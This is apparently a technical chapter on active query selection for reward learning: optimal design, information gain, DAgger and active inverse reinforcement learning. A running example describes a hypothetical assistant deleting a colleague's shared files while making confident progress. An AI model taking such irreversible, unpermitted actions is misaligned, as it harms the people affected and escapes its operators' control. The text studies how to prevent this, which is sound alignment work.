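Farthest-first selection uses only the distances between situations, so it selects the same ones whether people all agree about a kind of task or their answers are unpredictable. Optimal design and selection by information gain instead use a statistical model of people's choices to estimate how much the team can expect to learn from each comparison before collecting it.

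### The information in one comparison

Suppose an answer's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the team wants to learn the weights. Take a single feature with weight θ, and let x be the difference between the two answers in that feature. The Bradley-Terry chance that a person prefers A to B is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

*Fisher information* measures how precisely data determine a parameter. One comparison contributes

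x² × p(1 − p)

and after many comparisons the standard error of the estimated weight is about 1 divided by the square root of the total. The first factor grows as the answers differ more in the feature. The second is the variance of the person's choice, which peaks at 0.25 for a tie and approaches zero when everyone would choose the same answer. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare such a one-sided choice to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

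The two factors conflict, because a larger difference makes the choice more predictable. With a true weight of 1, they combine as follows.

| Difference x | Chance of preferring A | p(1 − p) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.17 |

The most informative comparison has x near 2.4, where about 92% of people prefer A. It gives more than twice as much information as a comparison with x at 1. A tie gives no information here because the answers tie only when they don't differ in the feature, so the choice between them can't depend on the feature's weight.

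Ties are most informative when the difference in the feature is fixed and something the team already knows determines how close the choice is. Suppose the team wants to estimate the penalty for breaking a rule, and only one of the two answers breaks it. Then x² is always 1, and the information is p(1 − p). This is highest when the extra help from breaking the rule exactly offsets the penalty. If the penalty is 4 points, the ideal task is one where breaking the rule gains 4 points of helpfulness. In the shared folder example it gains only 2, so 12% of people would prefer deletion and the information is 0.105. The team would need about 2.4 such comparisons to learn as much as from one tie.

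But the team can't find the tie without already knowing the penalty. Every optimal design for a Bradley-Terry model has this problem, since p depends on the weights. Shen and colleagues use the current estimate of p and update it after each batch. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) studies how to learn a person's taste in generated images from few questions. It replaces p with its average under a prior that favours neither option, and this average is 1/2 for every pair. All the questions can then be planned in advance, but the method no longer discounts one-sided comparisons, so it would rank x = 5 highest in the table above.

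### Four criteria and an equivalence

With several weights, x becomes a list of differences and the information becomes a matrix:

M = the sum over comparisons of p(1 − p) × x xᵀ

Its inverse, M⁻¹, approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights. If z is the feature difference in a comparison the model has to predict, the variance of its predicted reward gap is zᵀM⁻¹z. No design minimises all these variances at once, so the team has to choose what to minimise.

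| Criterion | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| D | Maximise det M | Make the joint confidence region for all the weights as small as possible |
| A | Minimise trace M⁻¹ | Make the average variance of the weights as small as possible |
| G | Minimise the largest zᵀM⁻¹z | Make the least certain prediction as certain as possible |
| V | Minimise the average zᵀM⁻¹z over the target distribution | Make predictions as certain as possible on average |

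Suppose the team's reward model has four unknown weights, one for each kind of situation, and every comparison is equally informative about the weight for its own kind. The D-, A- and G-criteria would all give each kind 500 of the 2,000 labels. The V-criterion's allocation depends on the target distribution. If the target distribution is everyday use, the V-criterion follows the learning-curve rule with α equal to 1, so the number of labels for each kind is proportional to the square root of its share, or about 1,114, 432, 330 and 125.

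Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the D- and G-criteria lead to the same design, provided that the predictions that matter are those for the candidate queries themselves. Let π be the share of labels that each candidate gets, d the number of weights, and V_π the average of x xᵀ under those shares. For ordinary linear regression, these statements are equivalent:

- π maximises det V_π.
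- π minimises the largest value of xᵀV_π⁻¹x among the candidates.
- That largest value equals d.

In the example with four weights, equal shares make the value 1/0.25 = 4 for every kind of situation, which matches d. Proportional allocation would make it 1/0.01 = 100 for pressured tasks.

The theorem lets a cautious team control the worst prediction by optimising the determinant, which is easier. It also provides a check, since a design is not yet optimal if any candidate has a value above d. Some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different queries, however large the pool. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) uses the theorem to choose among billions of possible sets of answers by examining only a random sample at each step of the calculation.

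Real reward models have many more weights. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, so a reward model with one weight per feature has about twice as many weights as the team has training comparisons. The determinant of M is then zero whichever comparisons the team chooses. A common fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal of M, which amounts to assuming in advance that the weights are not very large.

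### Three designs for preference data

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, apply the D-criterion to a set of questions whose candidate answers are already fixed. Their method, Dope, therefore chooses only the question, which makes it unusually direct evidence about the choice of situation. It has three steps:

1. Represent each question by the differences between its answers' features.
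2. Find the shares of labels that maximise the determinant, using a version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem that the researchers extended to lists of answers.
3. Draw questions at random according to those shares, collect rankings, and fit the weights.

The method chooses every query before the first label arrives. With numerical ratings, the largest squared prediction error provably falls in proportion to d²/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of queries. Uniform sampling has no such guarantee. If only one of L questions reveals some feature, uniform sampling selects that question about n/L times, and the same argument gives an error proportional to dL/n.

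On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Dope needed 300 queries to rank the answers as well as the closest rival methods, including uniform sampling, did with 1,000. The researchers simulated the feedback with the same kind of preference model that Dope assumes, so the result shows how well Dope can work when that model is right.

Shen and colleagues applied the D-criterion to a neural network by treating the inputs to its last layer as the features. They trained small reward models on embeddings from three language models and compared eight ways of choosing comparisons. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs, and selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs from a random subset of these. Larger existing reward models labeled the selected pairs in place of annotators. The two versions of the D-criterion gave the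 best and most stable results, and both worked better with small batches and frequent retraining.

The experiments also included comparisons across prompts, such as whether one answer is a better reply to its prompt than another answer is to a different prompt. In most cases this made learning more efficient, and it helped most with the method that looks for ties. But the simulated annotators could compare any two answers because they had a score for each, whereas a person may have no clear view on whether a good recipe is a better reply than good tax advice.

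Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on informative features, so it can miss Sam's folder for the same reason coverage-based methods can.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the D- and G-criteria are wrong for this problem because they consider only how uncertain each predicted reward gap is. If a gap is 5 ± 2, the model already knows which answer people prefer. If it is 0.1 ± 0.5, the model doesn't, even though its estimate is more precise. Their simpler method repeatedly picks the pair with the largest value of

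(half-width of the confidence interval) − |estimated reward gap|

A positive value means that the interval includes zero, so the preferred answer is still in doubt.

Suppose there are 50 unrelated pairs, 49 with a true gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. The number of labels needed to separate a gap from zero is proportional to 1/gap², so if each easy pair takes one unit of labelling, the hardest pair takes 100. A method that always queries the widest interval spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs about 50 × 100 = 5,000 units to settle the hardest pair. Zhao and Jun's method stops querying each easy pair once it is settled, so it needs about 49 + 100 = 149. Zhao and Jun also prove that, for a more elaborate version of the method, the main term in the number of labels is within a constant factor of the best possible when reward gaps are bounded.

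Averaged over 50 runs, the simpler method predicted held-out human choices in Anthropic's comparison data more accurately than five alternatives. When the trained reward models chose the best of eight new answers, two larger reward models also scored the simpler method's choices higher, but the advantage over the D-criterion was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Whether a near-tie is worth so many labels depends on the loss. Misordering the pair with a gap of 0.1 loses only 0.1 points of reward, yet that pair takes two-thirds of the 149 units. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should order all the answers correctly, not just identify the best one. The full ordering matters if training will use it, but a team worried about deleted files has little reason to settle which of two polite refusals is slightly better.

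### A rare prompt that random choice misses

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a large error, even when the learner can choose which answers to compare. The result is therefore about the choice of situation.

The proof uses a pool of N prompts with two possible answers each. The answers' features differ by (1, 0) for every prompt but one, and by (−1/2, √3/2) for the remaining prompt. The true weights are α × (1/2, √3/2), which makes the first answer better by α/2 on every prompt. Suppose the learner draws T prompts, misses the unusual one, and sees people prefer the first answer every time. The data then concern only the first feature, so the best-fitting weights of the allowed size are (α, 0). These weights select the right answer for all the ordinary prompts, but for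 the unusual prompt they select the wrong answer, which is worse by α/2.

With α set to 2 log(N − 1), this happens with probability at least 1 − 2T/N, or 99.6% for 2,000 labels (T) and a million prompts (N).

The result depends on strong assumptions. The budget must be far smaller than the number of prompts, the unusual prompt must depend on a feature that no other prompt reveals, people must almost never disagree, and the loss must be the regret on the worst prompt. If regret were instead averaged over a million prompts, the same mistake would add only about 0.00001 points. The example therefore matters to a team concerned about rare disasters, but very little to one that cares only about average quality.

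Das and colleagues propose an alternative called APO. For each prompt, it finds the two answers whose reward gap is most uncertain, then collects a comparison for the prompt where that uncertainty is largest. They prove that the worst-case regret falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, so quadrupling the labels halves it. Stratified sampling already protects against rare kinds of situation that the team has identified. APO could also find ones that nobody has identified, as long as the features distinguish them.

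### Bayesian information gain

A Bayesian version of the same idea starts with a probability for each hypothesis about what people value. *Information gain* is the expected fall in uncertainty about the hypothesis once a person answers. Uncertainty here means *entropy*, which for a yes-or-no answer with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit for a coin-flip and 0 for a certainty. There is an equivalent formula that is usually easier to calculate:

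information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the hypothesis)

The first term is the total uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the part that would remain even if the team knew the right hypothesis, because people are inconsistent.

Suppose the team thinks it equally likely that people judge only by helpfulness and that they also penalise broken rules. The table gives the chance of one particular choice under each hypothesis.

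| Query | Helpfulness only | With a penalty | Total uncertainty | Irreducible | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good recipes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A strong contrast | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| The shared folder | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |

*Uncertainty sampling* picks the query whose answer the model is least able to predict. It rates all three queries equally, because the team's overall prediction is 50% in each case. But the team would learn nothing about the two hypotheses from the answer about the recipes.

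One answer to the strong contrast changes the odds from 1:1 to 9:1. A second query just like it would then be expected to give only 0.21 bits. If the team chose a batch of 50 queries by their initial scores, it could get 50 versions of the same question. BatchBALD, one of the methods that Shen and colleagues tested, avoids this by scoring the whole batch together.

Maximising information gain is equivalent to maximising the D-criterion if the uncertainty about the weights has a normal distribution, because the entropy of that distribution depends only on the determinant of M, as Shen and colleagues explain. Information gain can also be used when the hypotheses are not sets of weights, and the same calculation applies to demonstrations.

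Robotics researchers used this approach to learn rewards from comparisons before it became common for language models. In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had a program generate pairs of trajectories for a person to compare, choosing pairs whose answer should rule out the largest volume of possible reward weights. This method, called *volume removal*, can favour questions that a person finds impossible to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) instead uses information gain, which it describes as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty. This leads to questions that the person can answer easily but whose answers the robot can't predict.

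*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses the formula for a different kind of query, in which a designer chooses between reward functions. In one example, the designer of a flight-booking assistant forgot to penalise overnight flights. The mistake doesn't show in training because the best flight there leaves by day. The query therefore offers two reward functions that both choose a suboptimal flight but disagree about whether to accept an overnight leg. In simulations with 20 queries, active selection clearly beat random selection.

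*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) tested information gain with real people, whereas those simulations used a program in place of the designer. About 40 people in each condition answered questions about what news they like to read. GPT-4 suggested ten relevant features, a Bayesian model chose the comparison with the highest information gain, and GPT-4 put it into words. When the same method was used to predict people's choices, predictions improved faster with these comparisons than with ones GPT-4 chose itself.

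### Information about what?

The best query can depend on which quantity the information gain is measured for. The most common choice is the model's parameters, which gives a score known as BALD. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) shows that choosing queries by this score can waste labels. In one of its examples, a flexible model is used to predict a curve between 0 and 1, but measurements can be taken anywhere. Measurements at widely spaced points far from this interval provide unlimited information about the curve as a whole, while the information they provide about the curve between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

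The same thing happens with real pools, because BALD doesn't account for the inputs on which the model will have to perform. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that models trained on examples chosen by BALD got steadily less accurate as the pool grew, since larger pools contain more obscure examples to choose from. This helps explain why Karamcheti and colleagues got poor results with active selection on questions about images.

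Their alternative is *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG. It measures how much the answer to a query is expected to reduce uncertainty about the answer in a situation drawn at random from the target distribution. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to work by David MacKay in 1992. EPIG needs examples of target situations but no labels for them. The team could therefore ask contractors only about invented medical conversations, choosing those expected to be most informative about the confidential ones that contractors must not see.

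Suppose the team is unsure whether people penalise broken rules and whether they like limericks to rhyme perfectly. It has one query for each question, and the probability of a given answer is 0.9 under one possible view and 0.1 under the other, so both queries yield 0.53 bits about the parameters. If an answer about a broken rule is equally informative about every pressured task, it would reduce the uncertainty about the answer in another such task by 0.32 bits. Pressured tasks make up 22% of the target distribution after harm weighting, so the query's EPIG is 0.32 × 0.22, or about 0.07 bits. If limericks make up 0.1%, the limerick query's EPIG is 0.0003 bits.

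Better predictions may still not change what the assistant does. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person but can take only four steps. It could ask how much the person likes each of four foods, but only two routes could turn out to be best. Both collect the cherry and miss the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

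Their method, IDRL, works as follows:

1. Draw several reward functions that are plausible given the labels so far, and find the best policy for each.
2. Pick the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the query that should reveal most about that difference, update the model, and repeat.

The second step uses the difference in reward because it doesn't matter which policy is best if they are almost equally good. IDRL would therefore make few queries about the near-ties that Zhao and Jun's method focuses on most. In simulated driving and movement tasks, IDRL needed significantly fewer queries than earlier methods to learn policies that were at least as good.

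This method fits the team's aim most closely, since its two candidate policies might be an assistant that deletes the files and one that stops to ask. But training a separate language model for every plausible reward function would take a lot of compute. An approximation that uses less compute would generate several answers to each prompt and select the one each reward function scores highest. EPIG needs no policies, so it is more practical if the team has a trustworthy target distribution.

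### When the model is wrong

The guarantees for Dope, APO and Zhao and Jun's method assume that people choose according to the model, at least approximately, and even a small departure can matter. Suppose people click at random 10% of the time, and the team fits the Bradley-Terry model without allowing for this. If the true weight is 1, comparisons at x = 1 give an estimate of about 0.89. The estimate falls to 0.81 at x = 2.4, the supposedly optimal difference, and to 0.56 at x = 5. Collecting more labels would reduce the random variation in these estimates but would not correct the error.

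George Box and Norman Draper gave the classic analysis of this problem in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design* (1959). They divided the average squared error of a fitted curve into variance, which comes from noise, and bias, which comes from using the wrong kind of curve. They found that when both matter, the best design is usually close to the one that would be best if there were no noise.

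For example, suppose the team fits a straight line between x = −1 and x = 1, but the true relationship also contains a term c × x². Under the D- and G-criteria, the team would take half its measurements at each end, which gives the most precise line. Spreading the measurements evenly across the range gives a less precise line that follows the curve better.

| Design | Variance | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|
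| Half at each end | 1.33 × σ²/n | 0.53 × c² |
| Spread evenly | 2.00 × σ²/n | 0.09 × c² |

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in one measurement and n is the number of measurements. The even spread has a smaller total error once c is more than about 1.2 times σ/√n. Since the variance shrinks as n grows and the bias doesn't, any fixed curvature eventually makes the "optimal" design worse. Measurements only at the two ends also can't show that the relationship is curved. This is a strong argument for drawing at least some situations at random from the target distribution, which spreads them in roughly the same proportions as the target.

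Bayesian methods can fail in the same way, because they measure uncertainty only among the hypotheses they start with. Suppose people strongly object to deleting a colleague's files but don't care if the assistant ignores a rule about file names. Neither of the team's two hypotheses allows for this. If the team chose questions by information gain, it would start with deletions, where the hypotheses differ most. Five answers in favour of stopping to ask would raise the odds of a general penalty to 59,049 to 1. The expected information from any further question about rules would then be almost zero, so the team would never ask about file names.

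Adding a hypothesis in which the penalty depends on the harm done would fix this case, but the team would have to think of that hypothesis first. The team can also draw the tasks for some of its 467 pressured comparisons, perhaps 150, at random from the stratum. If about a third of the pressured tasks involved trivial rules, around 50 of these comparisons would be about them, and the general penalty would mispredict many of the answers.

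## Choosing where to ask for a demonstration

To collect a demonstration, the team chooses only the starting point, such as a full shared folder and a request to clear some space. Ijju (2023) notes in *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* that this makes the query simpler than a comparison but the response more complex, since it could be any course of action from that starting point.

One demonstration also passes through many *states*, the situations at each step of the task. Clearing the folder might take 50 steps, and the contractor shows what to do at each one. But a careful contractor checks who owns a file before touching it, so the demonstrations never show what to do once a colleague's files are in the bin. An assistant that imitates the contractor imperfectly may well reach that state.

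### How small errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) address this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose an imitator chooses the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits, and the task has T steps. If it could recover from each error immediately, it would make about T × ε errors. But an error can lead to states that no demonstration covers, where the imitator may keep making errors until the task ends. The number of errors can then grow as fast as T² × ε.

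An imitator that has a 1% chance of error at each step and always recovers makes an average of 0.5 errors in 50 steps and 1 in 100. If it never recovers from its first error and gets every later step wrong, it averages about 11 errors in 50 steps and 37 in 100, so doubling the length of the task more than triples the errors.

Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects labels in the states that the learner itself reaches:

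1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the developer trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations.
2. The developer runs that policy and records the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those states.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole set, and returns to step 2.
5. After the last round, the developer keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

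In step 2, the expert can also choose some of the actions, which stops a poor early policy from filling the dataset with states that a better policy would never reach.

Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies has a cost of at most the expert's cost plus u × T × ε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the states visited across all rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over next. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which rules out most neural networks.

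The size of u depends on whether mistakes can be undone. If the assistant moves a file to the wrong folder, it can recover in a step or two, but permanently deleting the file might ruin the whole task. In that case, u is about as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain imitation. The team can't rely on later corrections to make up for irreversible actions, so it should run DAgger in dummy accounts.

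In a kart-racing game, a policy trained only on a person's laps did not improve with more laps. The laps were very similar, so they didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy trained only on the planner's runs often got stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of how to get out.

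### Calling the expert only when needed

DAgger needs the expert to label every state the learner reaches, so a 50-step run requires 50 labels. Later methods need fewer. *Physical AI* explains that in HG-DAgger, a person watches the learner and takes over when it struggles. This requires the person's constant attention.

Other methods let the learner request help automatically. *TubeDAgger* (2025) lists several, including SafeDAgger, which trains a separate model to predict when the learner is unsafe, and EnsembleDAgger, which uses the uncertainty of an ensemble of models. ThriftyDAgger requests help when a state is either unfamiliar or risky.

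A fixed uncertainty threshold can trigger requests at the wrong times. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives two examples from a driving simulator. When the car in front suddenly turned, the person thought they needed to take over, but the uncertainty estimate did not trigger a request. Later in training, it triggered one on a curve that the learner was already handling well.

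Cai and colleagues' method, AIM, uses a person's past interventions to learn when to request help. It trains a score to be −1 for the expert's own actions and +1 for any action of the learner that differs too much from the expert's in the same state. The learner requests help when the score is high. As the learner improves, fewer of its actions get +1, so requests become rarer. Training also carries high scores back to earlier states, which lets the learner request help before a mistake. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in the burden of human takeovers and in learning efficiency.

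*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) avoids training a new trigger for each task. It uses an existing model that estimates a robot's progress on a written instruction, from 0 to 1, based on the robot's camera images. The robot requests help if its estimated progress drops sharply over a short window, as when it lets go of an object, or stalls over a longer one.

The researchers tested the trigger on 150 runs in each of four simulated tasks. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs in which the trigger fired and the share of successful runs in which it didn't. At its most accurate setting, the method scored at least 0.96 on every task, higher than all five alternatives. Over three rounds of corrections, it consistently raised the robot's success rate in simulation. With the same settings, it also beat the alternatives in most tests on four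 real tasks, where a person provided the corrections.

But the team would miss its main problem if it relied on progress or confidence, because an assistant that deletes a colleague's files is making steady progress towards clearing the folder and may be completely confident. For pressured tasks, the team should instead pause the run before certain kinds of action, such as those that are irreversible or affect another person's files, and have a contractor take over. It should also have contractors check some steps at random, because its list of actions will have gaps.

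### Learning the reward behind a demonstration

DAgger and its later variants request demonstrations after the learner reaches a difficult state. A team can also choose where a demonstration starts. For example, *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024) selects whole episodes for a person to demonstrate, based on how uncertain the current policy is over a full trajectory.

*Active inverse reinforcement learning* chooses starting points in order to learn the reward that explains the expert's behaviour. The learner begins with a probability for each possible reward function, updates these probabilities after each demonstration, and uses them to pick the next query. It usually assumes that the expert is good but imperfect:

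P(action a in state s) = e^(β × Q(s, a)) / (the sum of e^(β × Q(s, b)) over all actions b)

Q(s, a) is the total discounted future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The constant β sets how reliable the expert is. The expert acts at random when β is 0 and almost always picks the best action when β is large. With two actions and β at 1, the expert's choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with Q in place of the reward.

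*Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) introduced the approach. Each plausible reward function implies a probability that the expert takes each action in a state. The method divides these probabilities into ranges, measures how widely the plausible reward functions spread across those ranges, and asks for a demonstration in the state where this spread, called *policy entropy*, is greatest.

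In the paper's simplest example, the reward peaks at 0.15 on a line of 21 points from −1 to 1, and the expert moves left or right towards the peak. After demonstrations near both ends, the method queried the points 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, roughly halving the interval that could contain the peak each time.

Whether active querying helps depends on how much learning about one state reveals about the others. In a 15 × 15 grid where only the position of the goal was unknown, active queries needed about a third as many samples as random ones to reach the same error. In a 10 × 10 grid where every cell had its own unrelated reward, active queries had no apparent advantage. Similarly, if people's objections to deleting, overspending and sharing private data all come from one general concern about permission, a few well-chosen demonstrations could teach the assistant a lot, but if each objection is separate,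 the team has to cover them one by one.

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, query the state where the learner could lose most:

1. Draw many reward functions that plausibly explain the demonstrations so far.
2. Find the best policy for the most probable reward.
3. For each state, work out how much this policy would lose under each drawn reward, and take a high percentile of these losses, such as the 95th.
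4. Ask for a demonstration where that figure is highest, then repeat until it is below a chosen limit everywhere.

In the last step, the team decides whether it can stop, for example because it is confident that the policy is within 5% of the best possible. In one gridworld test, random queries needed 3.45 times more demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. In another test, where people would critique the learner's behaviour instead of demonstrating, the improvement over random queries was small. Brown and colleagues think this was because informative states were so common there that random queries often found them.

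### A query that teaches nothing

These two methods ask for one action at a time. In 2023, Sehee Kweon and colleagues proposed a method that asks for whole demonstrations and chooses where each one starts. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues describe and test it in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For each starting state, the method predicts the path an expert would take and adds up the entropy of the expert's predicted action at every step. It then asks for a demonstration from the state with the largest total.

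Bajgar and colleagues built a small gridworld in which this rule fails. One corner is a "jail" that the agent can enter but never leave. All five actions there have the same result, so the noisy-expert model predicts that the expert will choose among them uniformly. The entropy of this prediction is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, the highest possible for five actions, and the expert remains in jail for the whole demonstration. The rule therefore selects the jail as the start of the first demonstration. That demonstration provides no information about the reward, so the prediction doesn't change and the rule selects the jail again every time.

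An assistant often faces choices in which every option is equally good. If it must name a backup folder and any of five names would do, nobody can predict which one a contractor will choose, but the team learns nothing about the contractor's values from the choice. The table compares this with two other decisions, each between stopping to ask and deleting a file. In the second row, the team knows that asking is better but not by how much, so the chance that an expert asks is either 65% or 95%. In the third, the team doesn't know which action is better, so that chance is either 88% or 12%. In both of these rows, the two possibilities are equally likely. All scores are in bits.

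| Decision | Action entropy | Policy entropy | Information about the reward | Information about whether the policy is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equally good names | 2.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best action known, margin unknown | 0.72 | 1 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Best action unknown | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Action entropy, which Kweon and colleagues sum, ranks the useless query first. Policy entropy avoids that mistake but can't distinguish between the other two queries. Bajgar and colleagues also criticize policy entropy for this, but their numerical example depends on treating probabilities of 99.97% and 99.999% as different. Lopes and colleagues' method would normally put both in the same range.

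### Learning the reward or learning the policy

The last two columns correspond to the two methods that Bajgar and colleagues propose. *Reward-EIG* is the information gain about the reward function from a demonstration that starts in a given state. To estimate it, the learner draws plausible rewards and simulates a noisy expert's demonstrations under each one. It then averages

log P(demonstration, given that reward) − log P(demonstration, averaged over all plausible rewards)

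In jail, every reward gives a demonstration the same probability, so the difference is zero.

*PAC-EIG* measures information about whether the learner's policy is nearly right in each state. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the policy's regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For every state, the method compares the learner's action with each alternative and puts the result in one of three categories:

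- "Correct" if the alternative is no better.
- "Approximately correct" if it is better by less than ε(1 − γ).
- "Not correct" if it is better by at least that much.

γ is the discount rate, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Losing less than ε(1 − γ) at every step adds up to less than ε in total. PAC-EIG is the information gain about all these categories together.

Measuring information about the size of the regret would be simpler, but it can undervalue useful demonstrations. Suppose the learner takes a safe action worth 0. One of the two alternatives is worth 50 and the other −100, but the learner doesn't know which is which. It knows its regret is 50, so a demonstration would provide no information about the regret's size, even though it could show the learner how to gain 50 points. PAC-EIG gives this query a high score because the learner doesn't know which alternative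 is better than its own action.

The two aims can require different queries. Suppose the penalty for breaking a rule is either 4 or 8 points, and breaking it never gains more than 2 points of helpfulness in the assistant's current tasks. Stopping to ask is best under both penalties, so PAC-EIG assigns no value to another demonstration. Reward-EIG still assigns it some value, because an expert would break the rule slightly more often under the smaller penalty, and the demonstration therefore gives some evidence about which penalty is correct.

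If a new tool later creates tasks where breaking the rule gains 6 points, the right action depends on the size of the penalty. A team that can foresee such tasks should include them among the states where the policy has to be right and use PAC-EIG. If the team expects changes it can't predict, it has a reason to learn the reward more precisely, even where the assistant already behaves well.

### A guarantee and its size

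Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG can't get stuck. If no policy yet meets the PAC condition, there must be a state in which the learner's action has a real chance of being clearly wrong. An expert would behave differently there depending on whether the action is wrong, so a demonstration is expected to provide at least

δ × (1 − e^(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4 × A² × (A − 1)³ × S)

units of information, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so dividing it by this minimum gives an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations.

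The limit is far too high to use for planning. For a 10 × 10 grid with five actions, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about nine trillion demonstrations. A version of the method needed about 50 queries in the experiment with these settings.

Bajgar and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for active inverse reinforcement learning with a noisy expert. Melo and Lopes (2013) had already proved a different kind of result in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner chooses from a finite list of possible rewards, and the expert may make mistakes. Under certain conditions, their method converges exponentially fast with the number of queries.

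### Tests in gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues ran 16 random versions of each of three gridworlds, with a simulated expert. In the first, the gridworld with the jail, reaching the goal earned 100 points and an ordinary step lost 1, but the penalties for mud, water and lava were unknown. With full demonstrations, Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG both led to an optimal policy within ten queries in every version. The action-entropy rule always chose to start demonstrations in the jail, which provided no useful information.

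The second was a 10 × 10 grid in which every cell had its own random reward and the agent could start in only two places. Each query was for a single action. The best method was a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the current policy is expected to visit it, and its regret fell to zero by the 50th query. Reward-EIG and the method of Brown and colleagues learned the reward about as well but had more regret. PAC-EIG without the weights was no better than these two, so most of the advantage came from ignoring cells that the agent would rarely reach. For the team, this is a reason to choose starting points with the target distribution in mind.

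The third was an 8 × 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere. Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG performed similarly on both aims, and the simpler method of Brown and colleagues roughly matched them. The action-entropy rule improved at first but made little progress after about 50 queries, because it repeatedly queried states where several actions were almost equally good.

### Whole demonstrations or single actions

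*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), compares asking for a whole demonstration with asking for a single action. A whole demonstration generally taught the learner more than a single action. But demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps, and the learner did better with that many separately chosen actions than with one demonstration, because some steps of a demonstration repeat information it already has.

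A single-action query can also target the wrong step. In an example adapted from Bajgar and colleagues, an agent makes two successive choices. The first gains or loses 2 points, the second gains or loses 10, and the learner doesn't know which option is better at either choice. The agent is equally likely to start at either one. The possible loss is greatest when starting from the first choice, because it includes the loss from the second, so the method of Brown and colleagues selects the first choice for the query. With a discount rate of 0.9, a clear answer about the first choice lowers the average loss from 10.5 to 9.5, while an answer about the second would lower it to 1. A full demonstration starting from the first choice would show the better option at both.

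Simulated experts can name the right action equally easily in any state, but real people can't. Cui and Niekum point out that people aren't used to judging the best action in a single state out of context. A contractor who sees only step 31 of a folder clean-up would first have to find out what happened in the previous 30 steps. The team could show the contractor those steps and ask for the next few, which would give enough context without making the contractor redo the routine beginning of the task.

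### From gridworlds to an assistant

The methods in these experiments are given the expert's noise level, β, which the team would have to estimate. Suppose one of two actions is better by 2 points, and the learner must infer which one from the expert's choice. With β at 1, the expert picks the worse action 12% of the time, so one observed choice should change the learner's odds by a factor of about 7. If the learner assumes that β is 2, the odds change by a factor of about 55, and a single mistake by the expert could make the learner confident of the wrong reward.

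Bajgar and colleagues also assume that the learner knows how every action changes the environment. An assistant's environment includes users and colleagues, whose reactions are hard to predict. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead has the learner explore an unknown environment, but Bajgar and colleagues say that its theory requires a perfectly rational expert.

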